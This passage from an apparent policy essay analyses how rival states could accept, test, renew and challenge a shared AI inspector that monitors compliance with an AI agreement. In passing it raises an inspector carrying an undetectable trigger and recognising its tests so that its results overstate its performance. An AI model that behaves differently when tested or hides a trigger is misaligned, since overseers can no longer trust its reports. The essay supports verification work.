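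The rules can also go out of date even if the inspector applies them correctly. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) discusses an agreement on declaring and monitoring large training runs. He points out that better algorithms increase the capability that a given amount of computation can produce, so a run below the threshold may eventually produce a model that the threshold was meant to catch. Models can also gain new abilities by using more computation when they answer questions, without a new training run. Rule 3 would miss both. A pass is evidence that the inspector applies the rules as written, not that they are still the right rules.

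Leaks can also get worse with time. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, warns that the monitored party has to consider what a rival may infer from stored data using future systems. B keeps every verdict it receives, so a verdict that reveals almost nothing today might reveal more in five years, when B can combine hundreds of them with power records, satellite images and job advertisements.

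### What A can honestly claim

"The inspector works" goes well beyond what an acceptance test can show. A could support something more like this:

> Between 1 March and 31 May, our testers tried to defeat the inspector identified by the attached fingerprint. They had its full weights, 9,000 expert hours and the computing budget in Annex 1. For each of the seven rules, they gave it 5,000 records that broke the rule, of the kinds listed in Annex 2, and it missed none. They found no method that hides nine out of ten violations of any rule. This statement expires on 30 November.

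Testing 5,000 records per rule supports a claim that the miss rate is below 0.1%, but only for the kinds of record in Annex 2. The fingerprint ties the result to the version tested, so the result does not cover a patched one. The expert hours and the level of access let a reader judge how likely the testers were to find a flaw. Daley suggests that tests of verification systems should also disclose their funding, use threat models that the parties agreed beforehand, be open to independent replication and give confidence intervals. A trusted panel could keep sensitive methods secret and publish the conclusions with their range of uncertainty.

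A would want a fuller version for its own government, including how many practice flaws the testers found, how well a program could tell the fake records from real ones, and which attacks nobody had time to try. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of test recognition alongside safety results. A should be careful about publishing the fuller version, because its rival B could use it to work out which flaws A would have missed.

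An institution can keep the wording of its findings modest for years if it insists on doing so. The board that oversaw Britain's Huawei centre reported "limited assurance" for several years in a row and explained why each time.

### Three ways to use the inspector

Whether a limited pass is good enough depends on what A and B will do with the inspector's reports.

| Use | If the inspector misses a violation | If it raises a false alarm | What the pass has to support |
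|---|---|---|---|
| Trial alongside human inspectors | The humans may catch it | The humans can see that it is wrong | No known way to leak secrets |
| Reports that trigger a joint review | Other monitoring may catch it | People read some of B's innocent records | Also, few false alarms and no known way to hide violations |
| Automatic penalties | Other monitoring may catch it | B suffers a penalty it doesn't deserve | Also, almost no false alarms, even contrived ones |

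In a trial, the first test on real records, human inspectors and the AI inspector read the same records and compare verdicts. Errors do little harm, but leaks are as harmful as in full use, so both sides need to be satisfied about the risk of leaks before the trial starts. B won't want A's inspectors to read its most sensitive records, so the trial might cover older training runs or less secret data centres. If the humans and the AI inspector agreed on all 52 weekly inspections in a year, the two sides could say with 95% confidence that they disagree on fewer than 6% of such inspections. But if nobody broke a rule that year, the only evidence about misses would come from the fake violations that each side mixed in.

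If a report triggers a joint review, the number of false alarms matters more. The illustrative list of disqualifying flaws allowed one false alarm per ten million ordinary records. An inspector that just meets this standard and reads a million of B's records a day will produce about 36 false alarms a year. A joint panel could review that many if B let it see the flagged records.

With automatic penalties, the same inspector would wrongly punish B about 36 times a year. If B had a 10% chance of really breaking a rule in a given year, and this would cause one alarm, only about three alarms in 1,000 would be genuine. If A has found a way to cause false alarms, it could also impose penalties on B whenever it liked. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. No realistic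 acceptance test of an AI inspector would justify automatic penalties. They might be reasonable for a rule that a short, readable program can check, such as a limit on computation.

The reviews also have to be fast. Daley notes that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after somebody has copied the finished model provides information but no warning. He recommends a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or suspended market access.

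### Expiry, retests and the right to challenge

A and B can use the arithmetic above to choose an expiry date for each pass. If A's estimate of the chance that B can fool the inspector starts at 5% and rises by about 2 percentage points a month, and A won't tolerate more than about 15%, the pass should last less than six months. If the inspector then passes a new test that catches 80% of flaws, A's estimate would fall to about 4%.

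That only works if the new test can find what the old one missed, so it needs the newest agents, some new testers and records in current formats. Daley argues for short cycles in which laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists repeatedly test what a monitoring system can detect, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. He says these could begin unofficially before any treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the system for verifying the nuclear test-ban treaty, a pace far too slow for AI.

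The sides also need to decide what happens if one of them hasn't renewed by the expiry date. If the inspector stops, a side that wants to cheat can let its pass lapse, but if the inspector continues, the expiry date has no effect. As a compromise, the inspector could go back one stage, so that its reports no longer trigger a joint review and count only as part of a trial, while human inspectors read the records again. A cheat would gain little from this, and an honest side could tolerate it for a few months. The sides could also run several separately built inspectors and review any report from any of them.

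A standing right to challenge would cover the time between retests. A could use it to demand a review without a report, for example after a whistleblower's tip, or to suspend the inspector by proving a flaw. B could use it to dispute a report. Unlimited challenges would invite spying and harassment, but a low limit can make the right nearly useless.

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington was asking for seven. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some doubtful sites. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than the results of a technical calculation.

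A and B would face a similar choice over how many of the inspector's reports A may follow up. If B breaks a rule once in a year with 36 false alarms, and A has to choose among the 37 reports at random, three investigations would include the real violation 8% of the time and seven would include it 19% of the time. The right to follow up is therefore of little use unless A has good intelligence about which report to pick or may investigate all of them.

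### Why a limited pass may still be worth having

A should compare the inspector with its alternatives, which are satellites, informants and B's word. Suppose these would catch a violation by B half the time, and the inspector would catch 90% of violations unless B can fool it, in which case it would catch none. After the weak test, there is an estimated 15% chance that B can fool it. If the two kinds of monitoring fail independently, adding the inspector raises A's chance of catching a violation from 50% to about 88%. A is therefore much better off adopting the inspector after even a weak test than refusing it.

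B also can't be certain that a method that fooled its own copy of the inspector will work on real records, or that A hasn't found the same method and decided to wait. A state considering a violation that might end the agreement will want a better chance of success. So the inspector can deter B even if B knows of a flaw in it.

Refusing to accept any doubt also has drawbacks. The parties to the 1963 negotiations disagreed about more than the number of inspections, but their treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive checks, and those tests continued. Opponents of a complete ban had argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. Daley points out that this was possible in principle, but the practical danger depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could always pick the most alarming ones. Someone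 will always be able to say, correctly, that an AI inspector could contain an undetectable trigger. If that is enough to refuse, A and B will never adopt an inspector.

### How a pass could breed false confidence

The numbers above hold only if A keeps up its other monitoring. But a government that has paid for a shared inspector and announced that it passed a three-month attack will find it hard to keep funding satellites and informants at the old level for the same purpose. Suppose A cuts back until its other monitoring would catch only 20% of violations. Its overall chance of catching a violation would then fall from 88% to about 81%, which still looks far better than 50%.

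But that average combines two cases. If B can't fool the inspector, A will catch cheating 92% of the time, so B probably won't try. If B can fool the inspector, A has only the other monitoring to rely on, and its chance of catching cheating is 20%, down from 50% with no inspector. B is most likely to cheat when it knows it has a method that works, so the inspector has made A less safe against the rival it most needed to worry about.

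Newspapers and ministers will also repeat that the inspector "passed" without saying which kinds of record and access the test covered, or when it took place. The officials who signed the first pass will have a stake in the inspector passing again. If the inspector can recognise the tests, its results may overstate its performance year after year, and each clean result will make the next look more routine. Daley makes a related point about espionage, that a better monitor can leave less room for agreement because each side fears what the other will learn from it.

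These arguments are about how governments behave after a pass, so the remedy has to be in the agreement, not the test. A and B could promise not to cut their other monitoring for a fixed period, such as the first three years, although neither could easily check that the other had kept the promise, and each would mostly be protecting itself. They could require any official who cites a pass to cite its expiry date too. They could start with the trial and move on to joint reviews only after a set number of retests. None of this would stop a determined government from fooling itself, but losing other monitoring is a bigger danger than most of the flaws an acceptance test is likely to find, and it is easier to prevent.
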